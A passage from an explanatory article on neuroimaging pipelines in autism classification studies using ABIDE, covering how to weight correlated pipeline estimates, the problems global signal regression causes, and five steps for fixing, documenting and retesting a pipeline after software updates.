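Here V holds the variances of the estimates and the covariances between them, and 1 is a column of ones. For example, three pipelines might give equally precise estimates, with those from A and B correlated at 0.9 and C's independent of both. A simple average gives each a third of the weight, while the formula gives A and B about 26 percent each and C about 49 percent, so the two near-copies together count for little more than C alone. The formula would also stop NIAK's duplicate files from counting twice.

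The weights are estimates, and small samples make them unstable. In a simulation with 20 pipelines and 10 people per group, the combined effect had a standard deviation 156 percent higher than that of a simple average. With 500 people per group, about ABIDE's size, it was 11 percent lower.

The method also assumes that every pipeline would give the correct effect in a large enough sample. Global signal regression may violate this assumption. In the three-region example from Gotts and colleagues, it turned one true group difference into three, so any mix of the results with and without it would be wrong, however they were weighted. Ozenne and colleagues acknowledge that bias in any pipeline also biases the combined effect, and suggest testing the pipelines for systematic differences. If results with and without global signal regression differ, researchers should report them separately.

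### From choosing a pipeline to updating it

The following steps use a fixed standard pipeline and check it. Each would have exposed or prevented a problem in the studies described so far.

1. Fix the pipeline before seeing the labels. Publish a dated plan that names the main pipeline, the second pipeline, the exclusion rules and the measure of success. Readers could then tell a planned result from the best of many attempts. With ABIDE, nobody can choose entirely blind, because the labels are public and earlier papers report which pipelines scored well. A final test on new people is therefore still necessary.

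2. Record versions and settings. Publish the container version, the settings file, the template, the output resolution, the atlas file and any random starting values. This would have shown that papers labelled "ABIDE, C-PAC" used data with different optional steps. It would not have exposed NIAK's missing filter, since the record would have said that the filter was on. To catch such errors, researchers also have to inspect the output.

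3. Publish the list of people and the prediction for each. For every person, give the site, the diagnosis, the test fold, and the score and label from each pipeline. Readers could then have checked the identical CCS and DPARSF results from Yang and colleagues, and the accuracy of 84.0 percent that is impossible with 60 people. They could also have counted how many people get a different label when the pipeline changes.

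4. Rerun the analysis with at least one other pipeline. Keep the people and the folds the same, and retrain the classifier on the new measurements. A C-PAC copy of fMRIPrep is a poor second choice after fMRIPrep itself, because the two are nearly identical. DPARSF is a harder test, since it differs most from the others and, as Li and colleagues note, uses a well-regarded warping program. For structural scans, a second package would have shown that the larger grey matter volume in autistic people depended on using SPM.

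5. Retest after any software update. Keep a fixed set of scans with their stored measurements and labels, process them again with the new version, and compare. If none of 100 labels changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3 percent, so a larger set is better. This check would have revealed the shift in measurements between FreeSurfer 5.3 and 6.0. Kiar and colleagues describe a similar test of fMRIPrep's long-term support version, which caught a release containing a significant change to the algorithm that had escaped review. If too many labels change, the clinic should keep the old version until the team has retrained and retested the classifier.
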